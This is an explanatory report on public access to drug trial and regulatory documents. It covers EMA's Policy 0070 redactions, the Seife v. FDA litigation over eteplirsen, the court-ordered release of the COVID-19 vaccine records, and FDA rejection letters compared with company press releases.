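An annex to the policy lists information that might qualify as confidential, but companies still have to argue for each item. A company can't redact how many patients it planned to enrol, but it may be able to redact some of the analysis behind that number. It may also be able to redact exploratory objectives, which are questions a trial investigates to guide future research rather than to support the current application. The annex gives the example of an anti-inflammatory drug trial that also measured patients' blood fats, which could show a rival what the company planned to study next.

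Exploratory objectives are the most worrying item in the annex for an outside analyst. They can include measures of safety as well as effectiveness, and a company might call a measurement exploratory because the result was disappointing. EMA limits this risk by allowing such redactions only if regulators did not consider the measurement when weighing the drug's benefits and risks, but outsiders have to trust that the regulators were right to leave it out.

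Readers also have to trust EMA's verdicts on the redactions, because EMA does not publish those verdicts. A reader who finds a blacked-out passage in a report knows that the company claimed commercial harm and that EMA agreed, but can't read the justification. Publishing a version of the justification that left out the confidential details would let readers judge whether EMA applies its test consistently.

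If EMA refuses a redaction, the company can ask a court to stop publication. EMA then publishes a version with the disputed passages hidden and replaces it after the court has decided, so a dispute over one paragraph does not delay the thousands of other pages.

EMA checks privacy redactions less strictly, commenting on the company's anonymisation report without formally endorsing the method. It recommends that the risk of someone identifying a patient be no more than 0.09. It calculates this risk as one divided by the number of participants who share the same traits, such as age and sex, so each patient should be indistinguishable from about ten others. Companies can choose a different limit if they justify it, or simply rate the risk as high, medium or low.

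Anyone who registers can read the reports on screen. To download them, a reader must give EMA their name, date of birth, passport or identity card number, and an address in the EU, either their own or that of someone acting for them. Readers agree not to try to identify patients or to use the reports to get a drug approved, and the company that owns a report can enforce these terms itself. EMA also expects people who reanalyse the data to publish their results so that others can check them.

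### How many commercial redactions EMA accepts

EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers 54 applications for 50 medicines, totalling more than 1.3 million pages. Companies proposed commercial redactions in 28 of the applications. They made 454 claims, counting repeated text once per document, and EMA accepted 24% of them. The final versions had commercial redactions on 134 pages, or 0.01% of the total.

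EMA most often refused a confidentiality claim because the company had not justified it well enough, which was a reason in 216 of the 345 refusals. EMA could give more than one reason, and in 172 refusals it found that the information was already public, which suggests that many companies had not checked for their own published results before making the claim.

The 109 claims that EMA accepted covered the following:

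| Type of information | Accepted claims |
|---|---|
| Amounts of each ingredient in the product | 39 |
| Details of laboratory methods | 24 |
| Future development plans | 18 |
| Contracts with suppliers | 11 |
| Manufacturing process | 6 |
| Payments to trial volunteers | 5 |
| Criteria for comparing how different formulations dissolve | 4 |
| Use of the drug in each country after approval | 2 |

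Most of these redactions have little to do with whether a drug works, but an analyst may need the details of a laboratory method to judge whether it measured the right thing. Someone comparing how often a side effect occurs in different countries needs to know how many people took the drug in each. The 0.01% figure doesn't measure how much such omissions matter, because one hidden number may be more important than a hundred hidden pages. But it does show that companies can publish nearly all of a trial report without revealing what EMA regards as a trade secret.

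EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, proposed that EMA review commercial redactions only when someone requested the document, instead of checking them all before publication. That would have saved EMA work on reports that few people read. But the redactions that EMA refused in the first year would have stayed in place until someone asked about them, and readers can't easily tell which redactions are worth asking about.

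Companies proposed fewer commercial redactions for COVID-19 products. Quigley reported that companies proposed them in only seven of the 46 COVID-19 procedures for which EMA published documents in 2022, and that EMA accepted some in three of those seven. Commercial redactions again came to 0.01%. The companies may have learned from earlier refusals, or they may not have wanted to look secretive about vaccines that governments were urging everyone to take.

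### Suspension, restart and the 2025 rules

EMA suspended Policy 0070 in December 2018 to ease its staff's workload during the Brexit move from London to Amsterdam, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. During the pandemic it made an exception for COVID-19 treatments and vaccines. For other drugs, publication resumed only for applications that reached a committee opinion in September 2023 or later, and at first only for drugs with a new active substance.

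The suspension left a gap of almost five years in publication. In mid-2023 EMA was still considering what to do about the drugs it had assessed during the suspension. Analysts can request the trial reports for those drugs under Policy 0043, but that process is slower. Unlike release on request, which is a legal right, proactive publication depended on EMA's priorities and budget.

EMA had planned to restore the policy fully in 2024, but did not widen it until May 2025. The policy now covers all new initial applications, extensions such as new strengths of an existing drug, and applications for new uses. It excludes generic drugs, biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) and hybrid applications, which rely partly on the trials of an existing drug. EMA and Health Canada have begun a pilot in which one of them reviews the redactions and both publish the reports.

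New guidance took effect in the same month. EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025) describes a mandatory form for anonymisation reports, which makes it easier to compare companies' approaches. The guidance also covers temporary redactions in trials that are still blinded, meaning participants or investigators do not know who is getting which treatment. Publishing interim results could reveal this and weaken the evidence from the rest of the trial, so a company may redact them. The reason for these redactions no longer applies once the trial ends.

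In August 2026, EMA's overview page still described the 2025 widening as a plan and gave the old deadline of 60 days after the Commission's decision.

### What analysts can do with the published reports

A published package includes the main text of each study report, the protocol with its amendments, a blank copy of the form used to record patient data, and the statistical methods. It omits the appendices that list results patient by patient, which the Tamiflu reviewers could read for some trials. EMA has long intended to consider publishing individual patient data in a second phase, but has not yet done so.

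The main text also contains case narratives, which are short accounts of what happened to patients who died or suffered serious harm. Analysts use them to judge whether the drug caused the harm. In the first year, companies blacked out the narratives completely in 27 of the 38 applications that had narratives to redact, and partially in the other 11. In 11 applications, they removed adverse reactions throughout the study reports. Privacy redactions therefore often removed the evidence that analysts investigating harm would most want to see, while commercial redactions affected almost nothing.

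A company that wants to hide embarrassing details could exploit the fact that EMA does not formally approve the anonymisation. But companies also had an honest reason for caution, because they are responsible for making sure that nobody can identify a patient, and blacking out text is the simplest way to do that. Patients with rare diseases are easier to identify because few people have the condition, and companies blacked out the narratives completely in seven of nine applications for such diseases.

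There were no reports of anyone identifying a patient in the first year, even though one company supplied a document whose redacted text was still readable. A member of the public noticed the day after publication, and EMA took the files down within hours.

EMA removed the codes that identify each patient from the 32 reports a researcher requested in 2014, so a reader could not tell whether a symptom on one page and a hospital stay on another concerned the same person. As a compromise, the researcher asked EMA to replace each code with a made-up one. EMA refused, arguing that a reader who could connect all the details about one patient could more easily work out who that patient was. The European Ombudsman accepted this argument but acknowledged that the rules on access to documents were "ill-suited" to giving researchers large amounts of scientific data.

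EMA has since become stricter. In its 2025 guidance, EMA tells companies not to remove whole narratives by default, and to explain the loss of information if they have to do so in an exceptional case. Companies should normally leave the names of adverse events visible. They can protect patients in other ways, such as by giving an age range instead of a date of birth. How much this improves the published reports will depend on how firmly EMA insists on the guidance, since it had already discouraged removing whole narratives.

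EMA surveyed users of its website in 2017, and 75 of the 100 who had opened the data called them useful. Dissatisfied users mentioned anonymisation, the lack of patient listings and difficulty navigating the files. However, 62% of the 131 respondents worked in or for the drug industry, and only 14% were academic or scientific researchers. Industry users said they wanted to see how other companies wrote and redacted their reports, and what their competitors were doing. The policy had given companies a new source of information about each other, as its critics expected, but the survey did not establish whether this had harmed anyone.

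A 2020 review of vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, shows how hard it is to assess harms with incomplete reports. Lars Jørgensen, Peter Gøtzsche and Tom Jefferson identified 50 eligible studies, but between 2014 and 2017 they obtained reports on only 24 of them, from EMA and the manufacturer GlaxoSmithKline. In these reports, which ran to 58,412 pages and covered 95,670 participants, they found that the vaccines reduced precancerous disease. They found no significant difference in serious harms overall, which affected 1,404 people in the vaccine groups and 1,357 in the comparison groups, but serious nervous system disorders were more common among the vaccinated, with 72 cases against 46.

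That last result is weak evidence of harm. It came from an exploratory analysis, and the confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 1.02 to 2.16, barely excluding 1, which would mean no effect. When researchers compare many kinds of illness, some differences of this size will appear by chance. In 2015 EMA also investigated two syndromes that people had linked to the vaccines, one involving chronic pain and the other a racing heart on standing up, and found no evidence that the vaccines caused them.

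The trials could also have missed real harms. Almost everyone in the comparison groups received another vaccine or an injection containing an aluminium compound rather than an inactive placebo. If those injections caused the same problems as the HPV vaccines, both groups would have had similar rates of harm. Jørgensen and colleagues judged that the reports described serious harms incompletely for 72% of participants, and the 26 missing reports could have shifted the results in either direction.

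The same three researchers had already clashed with Cochrane over HPV vaccines. In 2018 they said Cochrane's review, which relied mainly on journal articles, had missed nearly half of the eligible trials. Cochrane's editors accepted that the review had missed a few, but found that including them made little or no difference to the main results.

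## Seife v. FDA: a journalist sues for the data behind a disputed approval

When the US Food and Drug Administration approves a new drug, it publishes its own reviewers' assessments but not the company's full trial reports. Anyone who wants the reports must request them under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to federal records, and may have to sue. Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, sued after the FDA approved a muscular dystrophy drug in 2016 against its reviewers' advice. He obtained about 45,000 pages, but in 2022 an appeals court let the FDA withhold the disputed parts of the trial reports because publishing them would harm the company's business.

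### Why the FDA's reviewers opposed the drug

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. Patients have almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from strain, and most die in their teens, twenties or thirties. Eteplirsen, which Sarepta Therapeutics sells as Exondys 51, makes cells skip one section of the dystrophin gene's instructions so they can produce a shortened, partly working protein. It suits about 13% of patients.

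Sarepta's main study had 12 patients. For 24 weeks, eight received one of two doses of the drug and four received a placebo. After that, everyone received the drug. The internal documents collected in the FDA's *Summary Review* (2016) show that the study failed on its main measure, how far patients could walk in six minutes. After about three and a half years on the drug, the patients were doing no better than similar patients outside the study.

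Sarepta therefore relied on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement that stands in for a benefit the patient would notice. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease if its effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. The FDA's staff agreed that dystrophin was a sensible surrogate for this disease, but disagreed about how much dystrophin would help patients.

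Sarepta measured dystrophin in two ways and got very different results. The share of muscle fibres containing any dystrophin rose from 1.1% to 17.4% after 180 weeks, but the amount of the protein at that point averaged 0.93% of the normal level. The starting point was also uncertain, because only three of these patients still had usable samples from before treatment, and Sarepta had to add samples from six boys outside the study.

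The FDA then asked for results from a newer study. In the 12 patients with usable samples, dystrophin rose by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level, depending on how the analysts treated readings too low to measure. The increase was statistically significant, but Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the decision, wrote that nothing linked a gain of "3 parts per thousand" to any benefit for patients. The review team also suspected that the dose was too low and recommended testing a dose at least four times as high.

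The FDA's outside advisers voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval, but Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, decided to grant it. She accepted that the main study had serious flaws, but argued that regulators worry too much about approving a drug that fails and too little about rejecting one that works, a mistake that harms patients. She also told an internal appeal board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", meaning that without an approval the company could not afford to keep studying this drug and similar ones.

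Unger appealed. The board had no power to rule on the science, but it found that Unger had had an adequate chance to present the scientific objections. Its chair, acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, added a personal opinion that the data did not justify approval and that Sarepta had promoted misleading early results. FDA commissioner Robert Califf let Woodcock's decision stand. According to CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency*, Califf thought it would be inappropriate for a political appointee to change it.

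The public can follow this argument in detail because the FDA released the file, which includes the dystrophin readings for each of the 12 patients in the newer study. But anyone who wanted to check how the reviewers had interpreted the main study needed Sarepta's own reports.

### What the law lets an agency withhold

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that a person or company has given the government. For decades, many courts treated information as confidential only if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

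The Supreme Court rejected that test in June 2019, in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media. A newspaper had asked for figures on how much individual grocery shops received in food stamps. The justices ruled six to three that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and has supplied it under an assurance of privacy (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*). Most of an unpublished trial report easily meets that definition. A company no longer had to show that disclosure would hurt it for its information to count as confidential.

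But Congress had already added a separate harm test. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency can use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The amendment applies to requests made after 30 June 2016, including Seife's, which he made that December. The Supreme Court did not consider the amendment because the newspaper's request was older.

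The rule's effect depends on which interest Exemption 4 protects. If it protects secrecy itself, releasing any secret does harm, and the amendment changes nothing. No appeals court had decided this question before Seife's case.

### From the request to the 2020 ruling

Seife asked for Sarepta's submissions and the FDA's internal discussions of them. The FDA refused to give the request priority, and Seife sued in May 2017. He argued in the complaint, quoted in BioSpace's *Journalist Sues FDA for Documents Related to Sarepta's DMD Drug*, that the records would help show whether the FDA had approved "an entirely ineffective drug" or insurers were wrongly refusing to pay for an effective one.

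The FDA then agreed to release the records faster, and released about 45,000 pages between July and December 2017. Before releasing the trial reports, it sent them to Sarepta, which marked the passages it wanted hidden. The FDA rejected a few of these redactions and adopted the rest. Sarepta joined the lawsuit as a defendant.

Seife challenged four kinds of redaction in the reports on the main study:

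- procedures, such as the timing of certain tests and the dosing methods
- results, including tables of statistical analysis
- exploratory endpoints
- "unrelated adverse events", apparently those not attributed to the drug.

Seife's team compared a sample of the redacted pages with what Sarepta had already published. By Seife's count, Sarepta had to admit that 54% of the sample pages hid public information. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration et al*, the trial judge, Furman (2019), concluded that the remaining pages probably contained the same errors and ordered the company and the FDA to check everything again. Seife could catch these errors only where the hidden text had appeared elsewhere, so the comparison could not show whether Sarepta had been equally careless with information that was still secret.

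After the second check, Furman (2020) ruled in *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration et al* for the FDA and Sarepta on everything still hidden. He held that FDA regulations barred the agency from releasing the confidential study procedures, and that releasing the other three kinds of information would foreseeably harm Sarepta. He declined to read the unredacted pages himself. Judges in these cases normally rely on sworn statements from the agency and the company, which they presume to be made in good faith. So after more than five years of litigation, including the appeal, the FDA was still the only independent body known to have compared the full reports with the redacted ones.

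Seife pointed out that Sarepta had also applied for approval in Europe, where the regulator published an assessment when it refused the drug. This did not help his case, because the law removes protection only from information identical to what is already public, and Furman considered only what was public when the FDA finished releasing records in December 2017.

### Why a small commercial harm was enough

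The Second Circuit upheld the result on appeal in August 2022. In *Seife v. FDA*, Chin (2022) wrote for the court that Exemption 4 protects the commercial or financial interests of the information's supplier, and rejected the argument that it protects confidentiality for its own sake. An agency therefore has to explain how disclosure would damage the supplier's interests.

Sarepta had a reasonable argument that disclosure would help its competitors. Its chief of staff, Ian Estepan, said rivals could copy or adapt the study's design, work out what the company would test next, and use its data as a comparison group, which had taken Sarepta years and millions of dollars to assemble. At least three other companies were developing similar drugs. A comparison group is especially valuable for a rare disease because there are few patients to recruit.

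Seife's main witness on this point was Peter Lurie, a former FDA official. Lurie thought competitors were probably designing different drugs and would gain little, but conceded that the results had a "small incremental value" to them. The judges decided this concession supported Sarepta, reasoning that Seife had disputed the size of the harm but not its existence, and that the law set no minimum size. They also rejected Seife's proposal to measure the harm by how much value the information would lose.

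The judges also did not weigh the harm against the benefit to patients. Furman had accepted that the data would "undoubtedly help" people judge whether the FDA had followed the law, and Chin called the dispute inside the agency "concerning". But Congress had put no public health exception into Exemption 4, and both judges held that they could not add one. European regulators, by contrast, presume that trial data should be public.

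Seife nevertheless welcomed part of the ruling. In *Clinics Win Battle Over Meaning of 2016 FOIA Amendments*, an article from Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that represented him, he said he would quote the ruling in every future request to make officials show a foreseeable harm. That could work for an abandoned drug or for information no rival could use. It is unlikely to help much with a drug in a competitive market, where a company can nearly always describe some advantage that disclosure would give a rival.

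Requests for records did reveal a good deal about how officials had behaved. Retraction Watch's *Released FDA docs reveal details of agency's (failed) attempt to retract paper* describes documents, released through a lawsuit, about FDA leaders' effort to have a journal article on eteplirsen retracted or corrected. Emails released under the Act also appear to show an informal relationship between Sarepta's managers and Woodcock, according to Citeline's *Sarepta Complained To Woodcock About Exondys 51 Review Early And Often*. Exemption 4 protects what a company submits, so it is less of a barrier to releasing records of an agency's own conduct. An outsider may therefore learn what officials said in their dispute without being able to check which of them was right about the data.

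The trial meant to confirm eteplirsen's benefit ran late. Citeline's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that an FDA official pointed out the delay when the agency considered Sarepta's next Duchenne drug. The campaign group Public Citizen has since written that none of the five Duchenne treatments approved on the basis of shortened dystrophin, including eteplirsen, had shown a convincing benefit over placebo.

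### The COVID-19 vaccine records

Seife received most of his pages within seven months of suing. A later case was mainly about how long the FDA could take to release records. In August 2021, a nonprofit called Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency requested the data behind the licence for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The nonprofit's lawyer, Aaron Siri, has represented prominent anti-vaccine activists, according to KFF Health News. The right to records under the Act does not depend on the requester's motives. The nonprofit published what it received.

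The FDA estimated that the file had about 329,000 pages. It offered to release about 12,000 by the end of January 2022 and at least 500 a month after that. At the minimum rate, it would have finished in 2076, according to Snopes' *Does FDA Want Until 2076 To Release Vaccine Data?* (2021).

The FDA's *Defendant's Reply Brief in Advance of Scheduling Conference* (2021) gives the agency's reasons. Confidential business information and patients' details could appear anywhere in the file, so trained staff had to read all of it. Pfizer had already anonymised its data, but the FDA still found dozens of dates of birth and death to remove from a single batch of about 2,900 pages. Training a new reviewer took around two years. Rushing could lead to mistaken releases, and hundreds of other people were waiting for records. The FDA noted that it had already put about 700 pages on the vaccine online, including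 a 107-page clinical review.

Judge Mark Pittman accepted that the work would be a burden but considered the request of "paramount public importance". The *Order* (2022) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas required the FDA to release 55,000 pages every 30 days, 110 times the rate it had offered. The FDA could still redact records, as long as it handed over the redacted versions at the same time.

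The FDA had said it needed about eight minutes a page, according to *Federal Judge Tells FDA it Must Make Public 55,000 Pages a Month*. The file turned out to contain about 1.2 million pages. The table uses these two figures and assumes a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month.

| Pages a month | Full-time reviewers needed | Time to finish 1.2 million pages |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (the FDA's minimum offer) | Fewer than 1 | 200 years |
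| 55,000 (the judge's order) | 46 | 22 months |
| 180,000 (the FDA's highest rate in a later period) | 150 | 7 months |

The FDA's offer therefore amounted to less than half of one person's time. At eight minutes a page, one person would need 160,000 hours, or more than 80 years of work, to read the whole file. The FDA had met the first order by December 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *Child.'s Health Def. v. FDA* (2024). Unless dozens of people worked on the file, the FDA must have processed many pages much faster than it had said it could.

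The group sued again for the records on Moderna's vaccine and on Pfizer's vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds. The FDA proposed releasing them over at least 23.5 years, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas gave it about two (*Order*, 2023). In the same court's *Opinion and Order* (2025), Pittman complained of being "exhausted" by the FDA's attempts to pause the release of further documents about the vaccine's emergency approval.

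The FDA was right that other requesters would face delays. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Wright v. HHS* (2025) summarises a case in which another person was waiting for records. The judge agreed that the vaccine orders, which by then covered about 5.7 million pages, had created an extraordinary workload for an agency that had also lost staff. A court can order an agency to process one person's request faster, but it can't give the agency more staff to do the work.

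An agency saves time when the company marks the redactions, as Sarepta did. But Sarepta had little reason to check whether each passage was already public, and the FDA did not catch the errors. Seife's team had to find them by comparing documents line by line, so part of the work moved to the person requesting the records.

### A proposal to share data under conditions

In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (2021), the legal scholars Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski propose that the FDA share trial data with independent researchers without waiting for a request under the Act. They argue that the agency already has the legal power to do this. Researchers would have to accept binding terms similar to EMA's, such as a ban on using the data to develop a competing product.

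This would address Sarepta's main complaint, because a rival could not lawfully use the study to save itself years of work. It could also reduce redaction, since a researcher bound by such terms can safely see more than the public can. The FDA might then spend less time redacting individual words and more time deciding who should have access.

In his ruling, Furman read the FDA's current regulations as forbidding the release of study procedures that the agency accepts as confidential, so the FDA might have to change its rules or reject more of companies' confidentiality claims before it could share those procedures. Enforcement would also be difficult if a competitor abroad obtained the data. A ban on passing the data on would suit a university statistician better than a journalist, whose readers may want to see the evidence for themselves.

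There is also an argument for keeping the present rules. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that stronger secrecy after Argus Leader could make some businesses more willing to give the government information. This is plausible when businesses provide it voluntarily, but much less persuasive for drug trials, because a company must submit its results to sell a drug in the United States, whether or not the public will see them.

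## Drug rejection letters compared with company press releases

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug as submitted, it gives the company its reasons in a complete response letter. Until 2025 it generally kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug, so investors and doctors had to rely on what the company chose to announce. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned 14% of the FDA's reasons. The agency began publishing redacted letters in July 2025 but stopped for about three months in 2026. Lawyers dispute its authority to publish them.

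### What the letters contain and why they were secret

A complete response letter lists the problems the FDA found with a drug's safety, effectiveness or manufacturing. It may also recommend remedies, such as a new trial. The FDA and the company both have the full letter, and the company is free to publish it.

FDA regulations bar the agency from disclosing that an unapproved application exists unless the company has already made it public. The FDA reasoned that releasing a rejection letter would reveal the application. But *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (Ulrich and Lurie, 2025), a report from a consumer group, found that companies had themselves disclosed 97.6% of the applications they filed in 2016, so in most cases withholding the letters kept only the FDA's reasons secret.

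Herder (2018) pointed out in *Reviving the FDA's Authority to Publicly Explain* that company press releases were often the only public information about why the FDA had rejected a drug. An investor might use a press release to decide whether to keep the company's shares, and a doctor might use it to decide whether to enrol patients in another trial of the drug, but neither could tell whether it summarised the FDA's reasons fairly or selectively.

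The FDA rarely corrected companies in public, but it did so in 1980 over sulfinpyrazone, a gout medicine that its manufacturer wanted to sell to prevent sudden death after a heart attack. When the FDA refused, the manufacturer publicly defended its data. Two FDA scientists replied in a medical journal that the company had excluded some patients who died on the drug as "ineligible" while counting similar patients in the comparison group. The FDA could respond publicly because its advisers had already discussed the drug at an open meeting.

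In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters, but industry objected and the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, who became commissioner in 2017, started a pilot project and then dropped it. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, he later said the obstacle was the staff time needed for redaction and "never industry objections". In a related pilot that relied on companies to volunteer clinical study reports for publication, the FDA asked for nine and got one.

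### What the FDA's researchers counted

*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie and colleagues, 2015) covered every application for which the FDA's drug centre first issued a complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013, so neither the companies nor the researchers could pick out favourable cases. Peter Lurie, who led the study, was then an FDA associate commissioner and was later a witness for Seife.

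The researchers looked for press releases on company websites and through search engines (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015). They divided the letters and releases into separate statements, sorted these into seven subject areas with 64 subtopics, and checked which ones matched. A press release statement matched if it "covered the same issues" as one in the letter (quoted in Karst and Torrente, 2015, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*). This standard is generous because a company could mention a problem without conveying how serious it was.

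| | In the FDA's letters | Matched in a press release | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for refusal | 687 | 93 | 14% |
| Reasons concerning effectiveness | 191 | 30 | 16% |
| Reasons concerning safety | 150 | 22 | 15% |
| All other reasons | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| Letters calling for a new safety or effectiveness trial | 32 | 19 | 59% |
| Letters reporting higher mortality among treated patients | 7 | 1 | 14% |

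Companies issued no press release about 11 of the 61 letters. Of the 50 releases they issued, 13 matched nothing in the letter. So for 24 rejections, or 39%, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press release. Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, noted in The BMJ (2015) that no company published the letter itself. According to The Rheumatologist, Lurie told reporters that only a minority of the releases clearly stated that the company could not start selling the drug.

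Companies mentioned safety and effectiveness problems about as rarely as everything else, so they do not seem to have avoided those problems in particular. They were much more open about new trials, perhaps because investors would soon notice the cost of a trial and the delay in sales.

The deaths are more troubling, although a higher death rate in a trial can arise by chance and the seven letters do not prove that the drugs killed anyone. A patient considering another trial of the same drug would still want to know about the higher death rate. The researchers published only totals, and Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which six drugs had unreported higher mortality.

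For 33 letters, the company mentioned the rejection in both a press release and an SEC filing, and seven of those filings gave more information than the release.

FDA staff later made a similar count for refuse-to-file letters, which the agency sends when an application is too deficient to review in full. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found that companies had disclosed 16 of 103 letters and 35 (5%) of the 644 reasons the letters gave.

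### Whether the omissions were deceptive

Karst and Torrente, writing on a blog about FDA law, objected that the study did not say how many of the 687 reasons were material. This is a serious weakness in the 14% figure. The average letter contained about 11 reasons. If one concerned extra deaths and the other ten concerned labelling and factory records, a company that announced only the deaths would score 9%, far below the 91% for a company that announced only the other ten.

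This objection applies less to the figures on new trials and mortality, because almost anyone would consider those findings important. Companies left 13 of the 32 calls for a new trial and six of the seven findings of higher mortality out of their press releases.

Karst and Torrente also called the paper advocacy by "a hardly unbiased agency". The FDA had wanted to publish the letters for years, and Karst and Torrente suspected it was tired of staying silent while companies portrayed its decisions as arbitrary. The researchers did argue for disclosure in their paper. Outsiders could not read the letters, so they could not check how the researchers had matched statements in the letters with those in the press releases.

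In July 2025, the FDA announced that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons for rejecting drugs. It cited the study's findings that companies had not mentioned 85% of the agency's safety and effectiveness concerns or about 40% of its calls for new trials. The FDA's claim went further than this evidence, because both figures measure omission and the first appears to include rejections that companies never announced.

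A company can reasonably leave a minor manufacturing question out of a press release. But if the FDA's letter also reports extra deaths, a company that announces only that the agency "requested additional information" misleads its readers, even if every word is true. Omissions can also break the law, because publicly traded companies must disclose material information. Ulrich and Lurie describe a $4 million settlement between the SEC and a company that had not disclosed that the FDA recommended another trial.

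That duty may have some effect. Ulrich and Lurie cite research in which publicly traded companies were more likely than others to describe the contents of their letters. Smaller companies were also more open, possibly because one rejection matters more to a company with few products.

### Publication since July 2025

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters for drug applications submitted between 2020 and 2024. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) reports that the agency had since approved all of these drugs and that most of the letters were already public in its approval documents. Anyone who studied only this batch would see problems that companies had fixed but miss the drugs they had abandoned.

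The second batch, in September 2025, was more useful. It contained 89 letters sent since 2024 about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. The FDA also promised to publish new letters promptly. The agency still removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private personal information, but leaves in the company's name. BioPharma Dive reported that redactions covered large portions of at least a few of the letters published in July.

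Outsiders could now make some comparisons that only the FDA could make in 2015. PharmaVoice reports that the letters revealed discrepancies between what Corcept Therapeutics had told investors about the rejection of its Cushing's syndrome drug and what the FDA had written. *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, warned companies that investors might cite such discrepancies in lawsuits.

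In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling, acting for a drug company it did not name, petitioned the FDA to stop publishing rejection letters. It argued that publication "contravenes decades of agency practice with no adequate explanation" (quoted in Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). It also wanted the FDA to give companies more say in the process and to redact confidential information fully. The FDA paused publication that month. It confirmed the pause in July, then released at least 14 more letters within days.

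Most of those letters concerned product quality and manufacturing sites, whereas 87% of the letters in the 2015 study raised a safety or effectiveness problem. A count of the July 2026 batch alone would therefore show little about how companies announce the findings that matter most to patients.

The FDA was also preparing a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported that the agency planned to propose the rule in October. Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed publishing the letters, had resigned by then, but in October the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) still listed them first among its transparency priorities. On 12 November, Liu's *FDA appears to pause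 controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported what looked like another pause in publication. But by 2 December the FDA had posted two prominent letters it had sent in November.

One of these letters rejected Summit Therapeutics' lung cancer drug, ivonescimab. Summit announced on 15 November that the FDA wanted proof that the drug helps patients live longer, adding that no approved treatment for these patients had shown this. Summit's shares fell 10% the next morning, according to MarketWatch's *FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer drugs* (2026). The letter was on the FDA's website within 19 days of the rejection. In the trade column *Watchdog Wednesday*, Hobbs (2026) advised companies to assume, when writing their announcements, that investors will soon read the original letter.

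### Commercial harm and the legal dispute

Companies have two main commercial complaints about the publication of rejection letters. Before 2025, a company that had kept its application quiet could receive a rejection, fix the problems and apply again without the public knowing. Jungman (2025), in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics*, notes that publication may now expose such applications. The letters may also help rivals. Karst and Torrente expected competitors to monitor them, as they already did public listings of some drug studies.

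Publishing rejection letters probably helps rivals by showing them which trial designs the FDA rejects. The FDA considers this an advantage, because other developers can avoid repeating a failed approach and patients may be spared a useless trial. There is a stronger case for redacting a manufacturing method than for redacting the reason a trial failed. Partial redaction can also be unfair to the company. Mondaq's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition*, a law firm's briefing, warns that readers may misjudge a factory from inspection findings that the FDA has mostly blacked out.

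The legal objection is harder to answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) argues that the FDA is breaking its own confidentiality regulations, under which companies submitted their information. Ulrich and Lurie support publication, but they too think the FDA should change its regulations to authorise it clearly.

A 2026 paper by Gabriela Lenarczyk and colleagues compares the new policy with European practice. EMA usually publishes an assessment or a public explanation when it refuses a drug or a company withdraws one. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* that Lenarczyk and colleagues want the FDA to set a deadline for publishing each letter and to write a neutral summary when redactions make a letter unreadable. Companies would have to justify each proposed redaction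 by page and line, as they do at EMA, and the FDA would decide. This would meet the petitioner's request for a say, but it would also slow publication and take more staff time.

### Using the count elsewhere

The FDA researchers' method can be used on any document that the public sees only through its author's summary or a redacted version:

1. A holder of the full copy lists its important statements before reading the public account, and ranks them by how much each would change a reader's decision.
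2. The holder checks which statements reached the public in any form, and whether the public wording is accurate, vague or false.
3. The holder publishes the totals for each type of statement, and counts separately the cases in which the author announced nothing.

Lurie and colleagues did not rank the reasons by importance, so critics could dismiss the 14% figure. A second reader with the full copy could rank them independently, so outsiders would not have to trust the judgement of one interested party.

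Whoever holds the unredacted letters can publish such totals without revealing any secret, but readers can't learn from them that a particular drug has problems. An outsider can repeat the count with redacted letters and name the drugs, but can't count the reasons that the FDA has blacked out. If the company didn't announce those reasons either, the outsider will overestimate how much the company disclosed.

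## Redacted contracts in US securities filings

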